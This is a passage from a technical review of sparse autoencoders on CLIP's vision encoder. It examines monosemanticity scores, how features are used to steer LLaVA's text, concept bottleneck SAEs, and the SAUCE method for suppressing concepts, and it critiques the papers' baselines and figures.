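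Features score far higher than CLIP's neurons. Pach and colleagues report these results for Matryoshka SAEs of different sizes at layer 22:

| Units | Number | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's neurons | 1,024 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE with as many features as neurons | 1,024 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| SAE with 8 times as many | 8,192 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| SAE with 64 times as many | 65,536 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

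The smallest SAE has a large advantage, so the improvement does not depend on having more units. The highest scores are less informative because a feature that activates for only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1.00, and a larger SAE is more likely to contain such a feature.

The neurons' scores seem too uniform to be useful for judging individual neurons. At layer 22 they average 0.0135 with a standard deviation of 0.0003, and the average is the same at every other layer tested. The rescaling in step 3 probably explains this. A neuron has a positive or negative value on nearly every image, so after rescaling most images are near the middle of the range and all pairs get similar weights. The score is then close to the average similarity of two random images, whatever the neuron's top images look like. When Pach and colleagues compared the images with a smaller CLIP model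 instead of DINOv2, the neurons' average rose to 0.48, again with almost no spread. The features at layer 22 averaged between 0.59 and 0.63 in the same comparison.

The comparison mainly shows that features are more selective than neurons, as expected of units trained to be inactive most of the time. Stricter sparsity raises the score further but worsens reconstruction. In SAEs for CLIP's last layer, allowing one active feature per image instead of 50 raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.37 but reduced the share of variance reconstructed from 75% to 31%. Scoring only each unit's top 16 images, which are the ones people saw in the user study, would be a fairer way to compare how coherent the strongest responses are.

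The score has a more basic limitation for steering. It measures how alike a feature's images are, and it depends on neither text nor the feature's decoder direction, which is what an edit adds to CLIP's vectors. A feature could therefore have perfectly uniform images and a direction that doesn't affect what LLaVA writes. The scores in the table also come from SAEs trained on CLS tokens, while steering LLaVA requires one trained on patch tokens.

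Pach and colleagues acknowledge that features with high scores do not always steer LLaVA precisely. For example, clamping a feature for golden retrievers can make LLaVA write about dogs in general. They suggest that the SAE may distinguish dog breeds more finely than the language model does. Another possible reason is that features for different breeds have similar directions. In an SAE with 12,288 features, only 20 pairs of features had mostly the same top images, but features with separate images can still change LLaVA's output in the same way. Some features have no clear effect on the text. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later found that most SAE features in such models have low interpretability, low steerability or both.

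### A love poem about pencils

For the steering experiments, Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features on the output of layer 22, using two random tokens from each ImageNet training image. They inserted it between the vision encoder and the projector in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then clamped one feature on every token and passed the edited reconstructions to the projector. They left CLIP, the projector, Vicuna and the user's prompt unchanged.

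No layer of CLIP processes the edit after this point, so the experiment tests how the projector and Vicuna respond to a feature's direction. It does not show the effect of an edit made at an earlier layer of the encoder.

In the best-known example, LLaVA receives a blank white image and the request "Write me a short love poem". The image contains no objects, so any object in the answer must come from the edit or the prompt. With no edit, LLaVA writes a love poem that mentions the colour white. Pach and colleagues raise feature 39, which they had labelled "pencil" after looking at the images that activate it most. At moderate strengths the poem includes attributes of pencils. As the strength increases, it mentions pencils themselves, and at the highest strength it is only about pencils. The paper's appendix has similar examples with the prompt "Generate a scientific article title" and features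 for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows.

The gradual change is good evidence that the edit causes the pencils to appear. All the steered runs omit the same reconstruction error, so they differ only in the strength of the pencil feature. The prompt also gives no reason to write about pencils. Because Vicuna receives image information only through those tokens, the poem shows that editing the vision encoder's output can change the text.

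This is still a chosen example, and it also shows a drawback. The user asked for a love poem, but at high strength pencils replace love as the subject. An actual pencil in the picture would probably not have this effect, since the model could still write about love and perhaps mention the pencil. The strongest setting therefore seems to do more than imitate an object in view.

### Making knives and laptops disappear

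Pach and colleagues also clamp features to negative values to remove things from LLaVA's descriptions. One photograph shows a cutting board with knives and strawberries, and another shows a laptop beside a holder full of pencils. LLaVA first describes both correctly. As the knife feature is lowered, LLaVA calls the knives wooden utensils and then leaves them out, but still describes the board and the strawberries. Lowering the laptop feature changes the laptop to a computer monitor in the description and then removes it, while the pencil holder stays.

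The intermediate answers are informative because they are close to the truth. Someone who could no longer see the details that identify a knife might guess that it was a wooden utensil on a cutting board. LLaVA also still describes the other objects, so general damage to the image is an unlikely explanation, at least in these two cases.

But a negative clamp does more than delete the feature. In this kind of SAE, activations on real images are zero or positive, so zero already means that the SAE detects no knife. Setting the value to −50, for example, removes any knife activation and also subtracts 50 times the feature's direction from every patch, including those that never showed a knife. This may be necessary if other features or overlapping directions still carry part of the concept. But LLaVA's failure to mention the knives then does not show that the knife feature held all the information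 about them. The edit may have cancelled information held elsewhere, or the opposite direction may have an effect of its own.

Reconstruction damage alone is an unlikely cause. It is the same at every clamped value, so it cannot explain why the knives first turn into utensils and then vanish. It could still have made the knives easier to remove.

### One-word answers at strength 100

To test steering beyond hand-picked examples, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA, "What is shown on the image? Use exactly one word." They recorded its answer with and without a single feature clamped to 100, and used CLIP to measure how similar each answer was to the 16 images that most activate that feature. They ran this test for 1,000 features on the white image, and for ten features on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs.

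For comparison, random pairs of ImageNet images and class names have an average similarity of 0.185, which serves as the floor. Images paired with their correct class names average 0.283, which serves as the ceiling.

| Similarity of the answer to the feature's images | White image, 1,000 features | ImageNet photographs, 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Feature clamped to 100 | 0.259 | 0.263 |
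| Rise | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| Rise relative to the unsteered value | 22% | 25% |
| Rise relative to the distance from floor to ceiling | 48% | 53% |

The paper describes the result as a relative gain of 22% "within this range", but 22% is the rise of 0.047 divided by the unsteered value on the white image. The range from floor to ceiling is 0.098, so the rise is about 48% of the range, more than twice the percentage the paper gives.

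The floor of 0.185 is probably too low, because it comes from official class names, many of them obscure. On the ImageNet photographs, unsteered LLaVA normally names something unrelated to the chosen feature, and its answers still average 0.211, which is a better estimate of how an unrelated answer scores. Measured from the unsteered values, steering covers about two thirds of the distance to the ceiling on the white image and slightly more on the photographs.

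Steering raises the similarity as much on the photographs as on the white image, which also suggests that it does more than make LLaVA name an arbitrary object. Naming any object might raise the similarity on the white image, where LLaVA would otherwise have answered "white", but LLaVA already names objects in the photographs. A direct check would be to compare each steered answer with the images of another, randomly chosen feature. If the similarity fell back to about 0.21, the answers would clearly be specific to the feature that produced them.

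The average of 0.259 doesn't show how many features work. It could mean that clamping succeeded completely for about two thirds of the 1,000 features and changed nothing for the rest, or that nearly every feature produced a loosely related word, such as "dog" for the golden retriever feature. The features and the similarity measure also both come from CLIP, so if CLIP confuses two kinds of object, the test may count LLaVA's confusion of them as a success. Having human raters count the successful clamps would settle both points.

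### The missing baselines

The paper compares the steered answers with LLaVA's "original" ones, which probably come from LLaVA without the SAE, although the description of the test is not explicit. If so, the comparison measures the combined effect of the clamp and of replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction. An SAE of the same type and size reconstructs 76.6% of the variance for CLS tokens at layer 22, so the loss could be considerable if patch tokens behave similarly. But such a loss could hardly make the answers match the chosen features' images, so the lack of a baseline with the SAE and no clamp leaves the size of the clamp's effect slightly uncertain, but not its existence.

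The reported comparisons also don't include random directions. An experimenter could test a random direction the same way, by finding the images that lie furthest along it, pushing LLaVA's tokens in that direction and checking whether the answer matches those images. If random directions did nearly as well as features, the test would show that LLaVA responds to strong pushes in general, and little of the effect would be due to the SAE.

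It is also unclear how extreme a strength of 100 is, because the description of the test doesn't give the highest activations that these features reach on ordinary photographs. The strength that Joseph and colleagues used in CLIP can't be compared directly, since activations in two SAEs can have different scales. The results on ImageNet photographs suggest that the steering is strong. The steered answers match the feature's images about as well there as on the white image, so the photograph's content seems to weaken the effect very little, although this comparison involves only ten features.

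Pach and colleagues have published their trained SAEs on Hugging Face, so other researchers can run these controls.

### The first thousand features

The white-image test covers about 1.5% of the SAE's features. Pach and colleagues used the first 1,000 rather than a random sample, and according to the preprint, the ten features in the other version were also the first ten. The order matters in a Matryoshka SAE because the early features belong to the inner groups.

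Unless the paper states otherwise, its SAEs have four nested groups, which contain the first 6.25%, 18.75%, 43.75% and 100% of the features. In an SAE with 65,536 features, the innermost group is the first 4,096. If the steering SAE follows this pattern, all 1,000 tested features are in that group, and so is the pencil feature, number 39.

Features in the innermost group tend to be broader. In a smaller SAE trained on photographs of animals, plants and other organisms, Pach and colleagues found that the average monosemanticity score rose from 0.06 in the innermost group to 0.24 in the outermost. But that SAE's innermost group had only three features. The innermost group here has 4,096, enough to include features for things as specific as pencils, so its features may not be very broad.

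Testing only the first 1,000 features could bias the result in either direction. Inner features recur across many images, so the SAE has more examples from which to learn their directions, and common concepts are more likely to have one-word names that LLaVA uses. A rare feature in the outer group might have no visible effect. But outer features may stand for more precise concepts, so a correct answer would match their images more closely. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the average for the first 1,000 features is not a reliable estimate for the remaining 64,536.

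### Longer answers and damage to the rest

One-word answers make steering look easier than it is in ordinary use, because LLaVA has to name something, the white image contains nothing else to name, and one word can't show side effects. If clamping a feature on a photograph of a beach produces the word "pencil", LLaVA may have detected a pencil on a beach, or the edit may have erased the beach, and only a longer answer can show which happened.

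The NeurIPS version adds an experiment that addresses this. For each of 100 features, Pach and colleagues raised the activation and gave LLaVA ten requests, such as "Invent a new holiday" or "Propose a math word problem". OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the concept appeared and whether the answer still followed the prompt. To suppress features, they clamped them to negative values and asked LLaVA to describe images. GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether the concept was gone and whether LLaVA still described unrelated images correctly.

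They compared the features with difference-in-means, a common alternative that needs no SAE. This method subtracts the average activation vector for examples without a concept from the average for examples with it, and uses the result as the steering direction.

| Share of answers | SAE feature | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| **Insertion:** concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer followed the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
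| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| **Suppression:** concept removed | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

In longer text, steering made the concept appear in only 48.7% of answers, and 42.4% of all answers both contained it and followed the prompt. When the concept appeared, the answer followed the prompt 87% of the time (42.4 out of 48.7), almost the same as the rate across all answers. Answers containing the concept were therefore no more likely to stray from the prompt than those without it, so the poem in which pencils replace the subject may reflect extreme steering strength more than typical behavior.

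The SAE's advantage over difference-in-means is that it disrupts the rest of the output far less. The two methods remove concepts about equally often, and difference-in-means inserts them slightly more often. Part of the gap in disruption could come from the steering strengths used, because stronger steering generally inserts the concept more often and does more damage, and the table has only one result for each method. Matching the methods on how often they insert the concept, and then comparing how often the answers follow the prompt, would separate the quality of the directions from the choice of strength. The evidence for the SAE's advantage is stronger for suppression, because the removal rates are already nearly equal.

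The table has no column for LLaVA without steering, which makes both kinds of success harder to assess. A maths problem may mention pencils or apples anyway, so some of the 48.7% could have occurred without an edit. LLaVA may also overlook an object that is plainly in the picture, and the judge would then count it as removed. The damage figures also need a baseline, from LLaVA running on unedited reconstructions. If it described 85% of the unrelated images correctly, suppression would have lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, compared with almost 19 if it described all of them correctly.

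## Testing all 65,536 features of one autoencoder

Pach and colleagues tested 1,000 features, all from the start of the SAE's list, with one-word answers. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues extended the test to a whole SAE. They trained an SAE of the same size with the same recipe and steered each of its 65,536 features in turn on the white image. They released their paper, *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, as a preprint in December 2025 and presented it in 2026 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

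Inspecting 65,536 features by eye is impractical, so software has to name each feature and then judge whether LLaVA's answer fits the name. The results depend heavily on both steps.

### How CLIP-Dissect names a feature

The names come from a method that Oikarinen and Weng introduced in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) for labelling neurons in vision networks. It needs a list of candidate words and a set of images, which can be unlabelled:

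1. CLIP computes how well every image matches every word.
2. The researcher records how strongly the feature activates on every image.
3. A similarity function compares the feature's record with each word's record, and the word with the highest similarity becomes the label.

The similarity function is

similarity(word, feature) = log p(word | feature's top images) − λ log p(word)

The left term is high when CLIP gives the word a high similarity to the images that activate the feature most. The other term subtracts how well the word fits the top images of features in general, which helps avoid choosing a vague word that suits everything. Kulkarni and colleagues also use the chosen word's similarity as the feature's interpretability score.

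They argue that this is a more robust standard than the 16 top images Pach and colleagues used, because CLIP-Dissect takes all images into account. But Oikarinen and Weng's implementation gives weight only to the 100 images that most strongly activate a unit.

The label always comes from the list, so if a feature responds to koalas and the list has no word for them, the feature gets the best word available. For their main analysis, Kulkarni and colleagues used the 1,197 concepts of Broden, a dataset that covers both objects and simple visual properties.

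Oikarinen and Weng checked their labels on the output neurons of an image classifier, whose correct names are known. With the 1,000 class names as the word list, 95% of the labels were right. For randomly chosen neurons inside two networks, human evaluators gave the labels an average score of 0.655, where 1 means a label fits most of the neuron's top images. Labels for features may be better, because features are more selective than neurons, but a sizeable share of them are probably still wrong.

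### From an answer to a steerability score

Kulkarni and colleagues clamp the feature to 50 on every token and ask LLaVA to say in exactly one word what the image shows. A sentence-embedding model then converts the answer and the feature's label into vectors, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The feature's steerability is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. A feature labelled "dishwasher" that makes LLaVA answer "dishwasher" scores 1.

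They run the test in two versions. In the white-image version, the other features keep the values that the SAE computes for the white image. In the unit-vector version, they set all the other features to zero, so every token becomes

b + 50 × (the feature's direction)

Nothing from the image remains, and all 576 tokens are identical. The average score is 0.203 in the white-image version and 0.198 in the unit-vector version, so the white image hardly affects the score.

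Both averages are low. As a baseline, Kulkarni and colleagues steered CLIP's own neurons at the same layer as the SAE and got an average score of 0.173. As in Pach and colleagues' test, the average doesn't show how many features work. If an unrelated answer scores roughly 0.173, the white-image average of 0.203 could come from fewer than 4% of features producing their exact label and the rest producing unrelated answers, or from many features producing answers slightly related to their labels.

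These results are much worse than those of Pach and colleagues, whose steered answers covered about half the distance between random and correct class names. Three differences between the tests could each explain some of the gap. Pach and colleagues clamped features to 100 instead of 50, tested only features that probably belong to the innermost Matryoshka group, and compared the answers with images instead of labels. Scoring the same answers against both images and labels would show how much the labels matter.

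### The four groups

Kulkarni and colleagues divide the features into four groups by splitting each score at its average. In the appendix, they repeat the division using the neurons' steerability score, 0.173, as the cutoff for steerability.

| Group | Features | Share, cut at average steerability | Share, cut at 0.173 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable and steerable | 12,348 | 18.84% | 29.14% |
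| Interpretable only | 13,022 | 19.87% | 9.58% |
| Steerable only | 16,403 | 25.03% | 43.42% |
| Neither | 23,763 | 36.26% | 17.86% |

The paper concludes that the vast majority of features are not directly useful for explanation or control. But "steerable" here only means above average, and the average is low. It is 0.203 for the white image in the paper's tables and 0.232 for the data behind the groups in the appendix, perhaps because the labels came from a different word list. Either way, 18.84% is not a success rate, because many features will fall below the average however well the SAE works. If two unrelated scores are each split in the middle, only a quarter of the features will be high on both.

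Adding up the rows shows that 38.7% of features are interpretable and 43.9% are steerable (above average in steerability). If the two scores were independent, 17.0% of features would be both, but 18.84% are. 49% of interpretable features are steerable, compared with 41% of the rest. A feature's interpretability score is therefore a poor guide to whether it will steer LLaVA towards its label. This result is a reason to also test Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score, a different measure, before using it to choose features.

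With the steerability cut at 0.173, 72.6% of features steer better than the average neuron. Kulkarni and colleagues still describe the share of useful features as low, at 29%. But they left the interpretability cut at the average, which only 38.7% of features exceed, so the share could not have been much higher. Three quarters of the interpretable features pass the new steerability cut.

The appendix contains evidence against the paper's description of the features in the "neither" group as largely inactive. Only 4 of the 65,536 features are dead, meaning that they never activate. When Kulkarni and colleagues set features to zero one at a time, the reconstruction error rose by an average of 0.000016 for the "neither" group, about four times as much as for features that are both interpretable and steerable. A few very active features could account for most of that average, but the group evidently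 contains features that CLIP's vectors depend on. Some of them may encode things like lighting or position that no single word describes.

Comparison with a Top-K SAE of the same size raises a further doubt about the score. The Top-K SAE had 52,965 dead features, yet its average white-image steerability was 0.241, higher than the Matryoshka SAE's 0.203. It is unclear whether the averages include dead features. If they do, features can raise the score even if the SAE never uses them for a real image. If they don't, the Top-K average covers fewer than 13,000 features, which makes it hard to compare with the Matryoshka average.

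### What a wrong label does to the score

A feature with the wrong label can score low even when the edit works. Suppose a feature responds to golden retrievers but is labelled "sofa" because many of the photographs show dogs on sofas. If clamping it makes LLaVA answer "dog", the score is still low because it compares "dog" with "sofa". Oikarinen and Weng describe similar errors by CLIP-Dissect, which labelled one neuron "zebra" although it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" although its concept is probably closer to blue.

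Wrong labels mostly lower the steerability score, since they rarely match LLaVA's answer. In the human evaluation, average label quality was 0.75 for neurons with similarity above 0.16 and 0.53 for those below. Labels are therefore less reliable for features with low interpretability scores, so the test is most likely to underestimate the steerability of these features. Some features in the "neither" group may steer LLaVA well towards something that CLIP-Dissect failed to name. Bad labels could also produce some of the weak link between interpretability and steerability scores, because they lower both.

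Research on text-only models suggests that labels can matter a great deal. SAEs had done badly on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled the features of existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 using Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged by topic. They looked for features whose activity predicted a tag such as "baseball" and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but prompting the model still worked better.

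Besides using better labels, Jørgensen and Hansen filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, since they did not expect one value to suit all of them. Kulkarni and colleagues clamp every feature to 50, which may be too weak to change LLaVA's answer for some features and so strong for others that the answer no longer makes sense.

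### Which concepts the SAE covers

Steering LLaVA towards a particular concept requires a feature for it. Kulkarni and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect with five word lists and counted how many of the words the features covered. This count involves no steering, unlike Joseph and colleagues' "concept coverage", which refers to the words that features can promote in CLIP's classifications. VLG-CBM and DECIDER are earlier projects with lists of concepts related to ImageNet.

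| Word list | Words | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% |
| DECIDER | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.3% |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% |

The SAE misses 27% to 45% of the concepts on the two ImageNet lists, even though Kulkarni and colleagues trained it on ImageNet. They take this as evidence that an SAE trained without labels can't be relied on to contain the concepts a user wants.

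But the percentages make the problem look worse than it is. Each feature gets only one label, so if a list contains both "car" and "automobile", a feature labeled "car" can't also cover "automobile". Longer lists have more such pairs, and a list of 20,000 common English words also includes many that no picture could show. The number of covered words rises from 1,153 with the shortest list to 5,596 with the longest.

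A high count is also weak evidence that the features represent the words well. If any label counts, however poor the match, giving each of the 65,536 features a random word would cover practically all of Broden and about 96% of the 20,000 English words. A low count shows that CLIP-Dissect keeps choosing the same words, which could be because the SAE has many features for similar things or because CLIP prefers certain words. A more useful test for a missing word would be to find the feature that best predicts it and measure how well it does so.

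### Pruning the SAE and adding named concepts

The proposed remedy is a concept bottleneck SAE. A concept bottleneck is a layer in which every unit stands for a concept that someone has named in advance. Kulkarni and colleagues attach one to a reduced SAE:

1. They add up each feature's interpretability and steerability scores, keep the 30,000 features with the highest totals and delete the other 35,536.
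2. They take a list of wanted concepts and cross out those that the retained features already cover.
3. They add a unit for each remaining concept, with its own encoder weights and its own decoder direction.
4. They train the new units and leave the retained features frozen.

The reconstruction of each vector is now the sum of the retained features, the offset b and the contributions of the five most active new units.

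The list of 4,729 wanted concepts came from VLG-CBM. According to the appendix, the finished system has 32,169 units, which implies that about 2,169 are new. The retained features would then cover about 2,560 of the concepts, compared with 3,445 for the full SAE. If both counts use the same labels, about 885 of the new units, or two fifths, restore concepts that the pruning removed.

Three losses train the new units. The reconstruction loss is the same squared error as in an ordinary SAE, and it makes the units recover information that pruning removed. The interpretability loss ties each unit to its name. A small CLIP model scores every training image for every concept, and the loss pushes the unit's activations across a batch of images to follow those scores:

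loss = −Σ_concepts cosine(c³, y³)

Here c lists one unit's activations over the batch and y lists CLIP's scores for its concept. Cubing the values gives more weight to the images that show the concept most clearly.

The steerability loss passes the rebuilt vector through the concept encoder again and compares the output with the same CLIP scores. If the decoder has added "ticket" to the vector, the concept encoder should detect it. This loss trains only the decoder directions, while the interpretability loss trains only the encoder. The steerability loss doesn't use a language model, so it rewards directions that the concept encoder can detect, in the hope that Vicuna can detect them too. Adding this loss raised measured steerability by 2.9%.

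### Results on three models

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the system on LLaVA-1.5, on a version of LLaVA-MORE that combines the DINOv2 vision encoder with Gemma 2, and on UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP's vectors. For UnCLIP, steerability is the similarity between the generated image and the 16 images that most activate the feature, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those for text.

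| Model | Units | Interpretability | Steerability, unit-vector | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| | Concept bottleneck SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |
| LLaVA-MORE | SAE | 0.194 | 0.179 | 0.177 |
| | Concept bottleneck SAE | 0.291 | 0.192 | 0.189 |
| UnCLIP | SAE | 0.058 | 0.642 | 0.654 |
| | Concept bottleneck SAE | 0.092 | 0.659 | 0.664 |

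Every score improves. The paper reports average gains of 32.1% in interpretability (which also includes the monosemanticity score) and 14.5% in steerability.

The average gain in steerability is wrong. It is calculated from the gains given in the text for LLaVA-1.5 (27.5%), LLaVA-MORE (14.0%) and UnCLIP (2.1%), but the LLaVA-MORE figure is the sum of two gains when it should be their average. The table shows gains of 7.3% (from 0.179 to 0.192) and 6.8% (from 0.177 to 0.189), which average 7.0%. With this correction, the overall gain is 12.2%. The preprint has the same error. The other averages agree with the table.

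### Where the improvement comes from

For LLaVA-1.5, the paper also gives separate averages for the features that were kept, the features that were deleted and the units that were added:

| Units | Interpretability | Steerability, unit-vector | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained features | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
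| Added units | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Full system | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The retained features alone score slightly higher on steerability than the full system. The average rose because Kulkarni and colleagues deleted the features that had scored badly on the same kind of test. Training did not improve the remaining features, whose weights stayed frozen. The average rises further when they keep fewer features, which they explain the same way. Anyone with the original SAE could get the same benefit by ranking its features and using only the best ones.

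In an appendix experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues pruned by interpretability alone, and steerability improved less. Steerability in the finished system was 0.216 in the unit-vector version and 0.220 in the white-image version, gains of 9% and 8%. The gains were 32% and 23% when the pruning also took steerability into account.

The pruning and the evaluation may not have used exactly the same scores. Pruning by interpretability alone gave an average interpretability of 0.233, lower than the 0.238 of the features kept under the combined rule. If the scores had been the same, keeping the 30,000 most interpretable features would have given the highest possible average. The labels or the CLIP model probably differed. But the selection and the evaluation both still used the white image and asked for a single word. A better test would choose features this way and then steer them on photographs,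 with questions that call for longer answers.

Pruning the weakest features removed little information from the vectors. CLIP classified 74.07% of ImageNet images correctly from the original SAE's reconstructions and 73.78% from those of the concept bottleneck SAE, which has half as many units. When Kulkarni and colleagues pruned by steerability alone, accuracy fell to 70.99%.

### What the added units contribute

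The added units steer better than the average original feature, by 17% in the unit-vector version and 8% in the white-image version, but less well than the retained features. Selection can't explain their advantage over the average feature, because Kulkarni and colleagues did not choose these units by their steerability. The units also had to cover concepts that the retained features lacked, and those concepts may be harder. Their main benefit is that a user can ask for a concept by name and get a unit trained for it.

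Some of the measured advantage may come from the labels. Training makes an added unit follow CLIP's scores for one word, so CLIP-Dissect is more likely to label it correctly, and a wrong label is less likely to lower its steerability score. The same training partly explains the units' high interpretability, which is measured by how well a unit agrees with CLIP. However, Kulkarni and colleagues used a larger CLIP model for evaluation than for training, and the full system kept its lead when they switched to other image-text models.

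An SAE may not be necessary for concepts that someone can list in advance, though it can add features for concepts that nobody thought to list. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a bottleneck with all the named concepts and no SAE. It scored 0.238 and 0.232 for steerability on the two versions of the test, above the original SAE on both. The combined system scored higher still, but it benefited from selection.

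Results for individual units are uneven in the paper's examples. Among the added units, "ticket" made LLaVA answer "a ticket" and "heel" made it answer "foot", but "canine" produced "computer". A retained feature labelled "toiletries" produced "strawberry", while a deleted feature labelled "floral design" produced "flower", which many users would count as a success.

### Whether the scores carry over to other models

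The procedure ran on all three models, but there is little evidence for its effect outside LLaVA-1.5. On LLaVA-MORE, steerability rose by only 0.012 to 0.013, even though pruning should raise the average almost automatically. Co-author Kowshik Thopalli makes a broader claim on the website of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where four of the paper's six authors work, saying that the technique "will work for any multimodal foundation model".

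A feature that steers one model well may also do little in another. Kulkarni and colleagues compared 1,329 named concepts that had added units in both the LLaVA-1.5 and UnCLIP systems. The correlation between a concept's steerability in the two systems was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. The models use different CLIP encoders and layers, and the two scores measure different things, so a high correlation was unlikely. Even so, a steerability score from one model is no basis for choosing features in another, and the pruning would require new measurements for each model.

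## Suppressing chosen concepts in image descriptions

Steering on a blank image helps test a feature, but a more practical goal is to have the model describe a photograph without mentioning one thing, such as a private detail or an injury. In *SAUCE*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried this for 60 concepts on LLaVA-1.5-7B and on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a multimodal language model from Meta. They call it unlearning, although their method doesn't change either model's weights.

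Li and colleagues withdrew the preprint four days after posting it, with the comment "More comparative experiments are needed". A version by Geng and Li (2025) then appeared at ICCV, a large computer vision conference. The results below come from the preprint unless stated otherwise. In the supplement to the ICCV version of *SAUCE* (2025), LLaVA's suppression scores for colours, emotions and materials average to exactly the scores reported in the preprint, so at least those results seem unchanged.

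### Choosing a feature by comparing two sets of images

Kulkarni and colleagues started with features and looked for names. Li and colleagues start with a concept, such as "bird", and look for its feature. They run 200 images that show the concept and a set of images without it through the SAE, then score every feature:

score = (feature's mean activation ÷ sum of all features' mean activations, on images with the concept) − (the same ratio on images without it)

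The formula comes from *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), a method for removing concepts from image generators. A set of busy images activates every feature more strongly, and dividing by the sum prevents this from raising every feature's score.

Suppose the mean activations add up to 50 in each set. A bird feature averages 2 on the bird photographs and 0.1 on the others, so it scores 0.04 − 0.002 = 0.038. A leaf feature averages 3 and 2.5, so it scores 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01. The bird feature scores higher even though the leaf feature is more active on the bird photographs. But if the other photographs were mostly taken indoors and the leaf feature averaged only 0.5 on them, it would score 0.05 and the method would suppress the leaf feature. The result therefore depends heavily on the comparison images, and Li and colleagues specify only that these lack the concept.

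According to the supplement, the method edits only the top feature for a concrete concept and the top two for an abstract one. The formula always ranks some feature first, even when the SAE has no good feature for the concept, which Kulkarni and colleagues found is common.

### Multiplying the feature by −0.5

The SAE used for LLaVA has 65,536 features and sits at the encoder's penultimate layer, where LLaVA takes its patch tokens. For each image, the method multiplies the chosen feature's activation by −0.5 and passes on the edited reconstruction. An activation of 4 becomes −2, so the vector moves six units against the feature's direction.

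Because this method scales the feature's activation, it steers only patches where the feature is already active, whereas the negative clamps that Pach and colleagues used on knives and laptops also steer the other patches. Every patch that goes through the SAE still loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Li and colleagues wanted features that describe the whole image, so they trained the SAE on one vector per image, the last image token. This choice makes sense in a text-generating model, where only the last token can attend to all the others. In CLIP, every token can attend to every other, the CLS token comes first in the sequence, and the last token represents the patch in the bottom right corner. By the penultimate layer, that token will have picked up some information from elsewhere in the image, but there is no reason to expect it to summarise the scene.

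Neither the preprint nor the supplement specifies which tokens the method edits at inference. Most likely the SAE processes all of them, including hundreds of positions it wasn't trained on. If it edited only the last token, which is a single corner patch, LLaVA would still receive 575 untouched patches, and the large effects reported below would be hard to explain. The supplement also mentions that too strong a sparsity penalty could make the model output "The, The, The...", and damage to one corner patch probably wouldn't cause that.

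### The concepts and the five measures

The concrete concepts are ten sports and 20 objects, from cats and cars to bulbuls (songbirds) and langurs (monkeys). The abstract ones are ten colours, ten emotions and ten materials. Each concept has 200 images for selecting features and another 50 for testing.

Li and colleagues say that the object images come from ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. Bulbuls and langurs are each a single class, so most of their 250 images must have come from somewhere else, possibly from the training images that the SAE had already seen.

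There are two measures of suppression and three of what remains:

- Generative unlearning accuracy is the share of descriptions that omit the concept. The model describes the image in detail, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether the text refers to the concept.
- Discriminative unlearning accuracy is the share of direct questions to which the model's answer no longer recognises the concept. For objects, the question is whether the image contains one. For the other domains, the examples include open questions such as "What is the sport in the picture?"
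- In-domain retention is the share of other concepts from the same domain that survive, such as tigers when the target is cats.
- Cross-domain retention is the same for concepts from other domains, such as colours when the target is cats.
- MME is an existing benchmark of general visual skills, including counting objects and recognising landmarks.

### Results on LLaVA and Llama

For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models with four unlearning methods that change weights. The two best were KL minimisation, which trains the model to get the target concept wrong while keeping its other answers close to the original ones, and preference optimisation, which trains it to refuse questions about the concept. The results for LLaVA are:

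| Concepts and method | Omitted from description | Not recognised when asked | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete: KL minimisation | 70.5% | 79.7% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 90.2% |
| Concrete: preference optimisation | 74.6% | 77.9% | 84.7% | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| Concrete: SAUCE | 86.3% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 90.1% |
| Abstract: KL minimisation | 59.4% | 64.1% | 77.6% | 85.9% | 82.0% |
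| Abstract: preference optimisation | 61.3% | 64.6% | 80.3% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Abstract: SAUCE | 83.1% | 87.4% | 82.7% | 83.4% | 85.2% |

SAUCE suppresses concepts more often than any competing method, by about 12 points for concrete concepts and 22 for abstract ones. On Llama, it scores 93.8% and 94.1% for concrete concepts and 86.3% and 90.5% for abstract ones, again well above the other methods.

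SAUCE leads less consistently in retention. It has the best in-domain retention in all four combinations of model and task, but for abstract concepts its cross-domain retention is behind KL minimisation on LLaVA and behind preference optimisation on Llama (86.5% against 88.3%). It never has the best MME score, although it is at most 2.4 points behind the leader.

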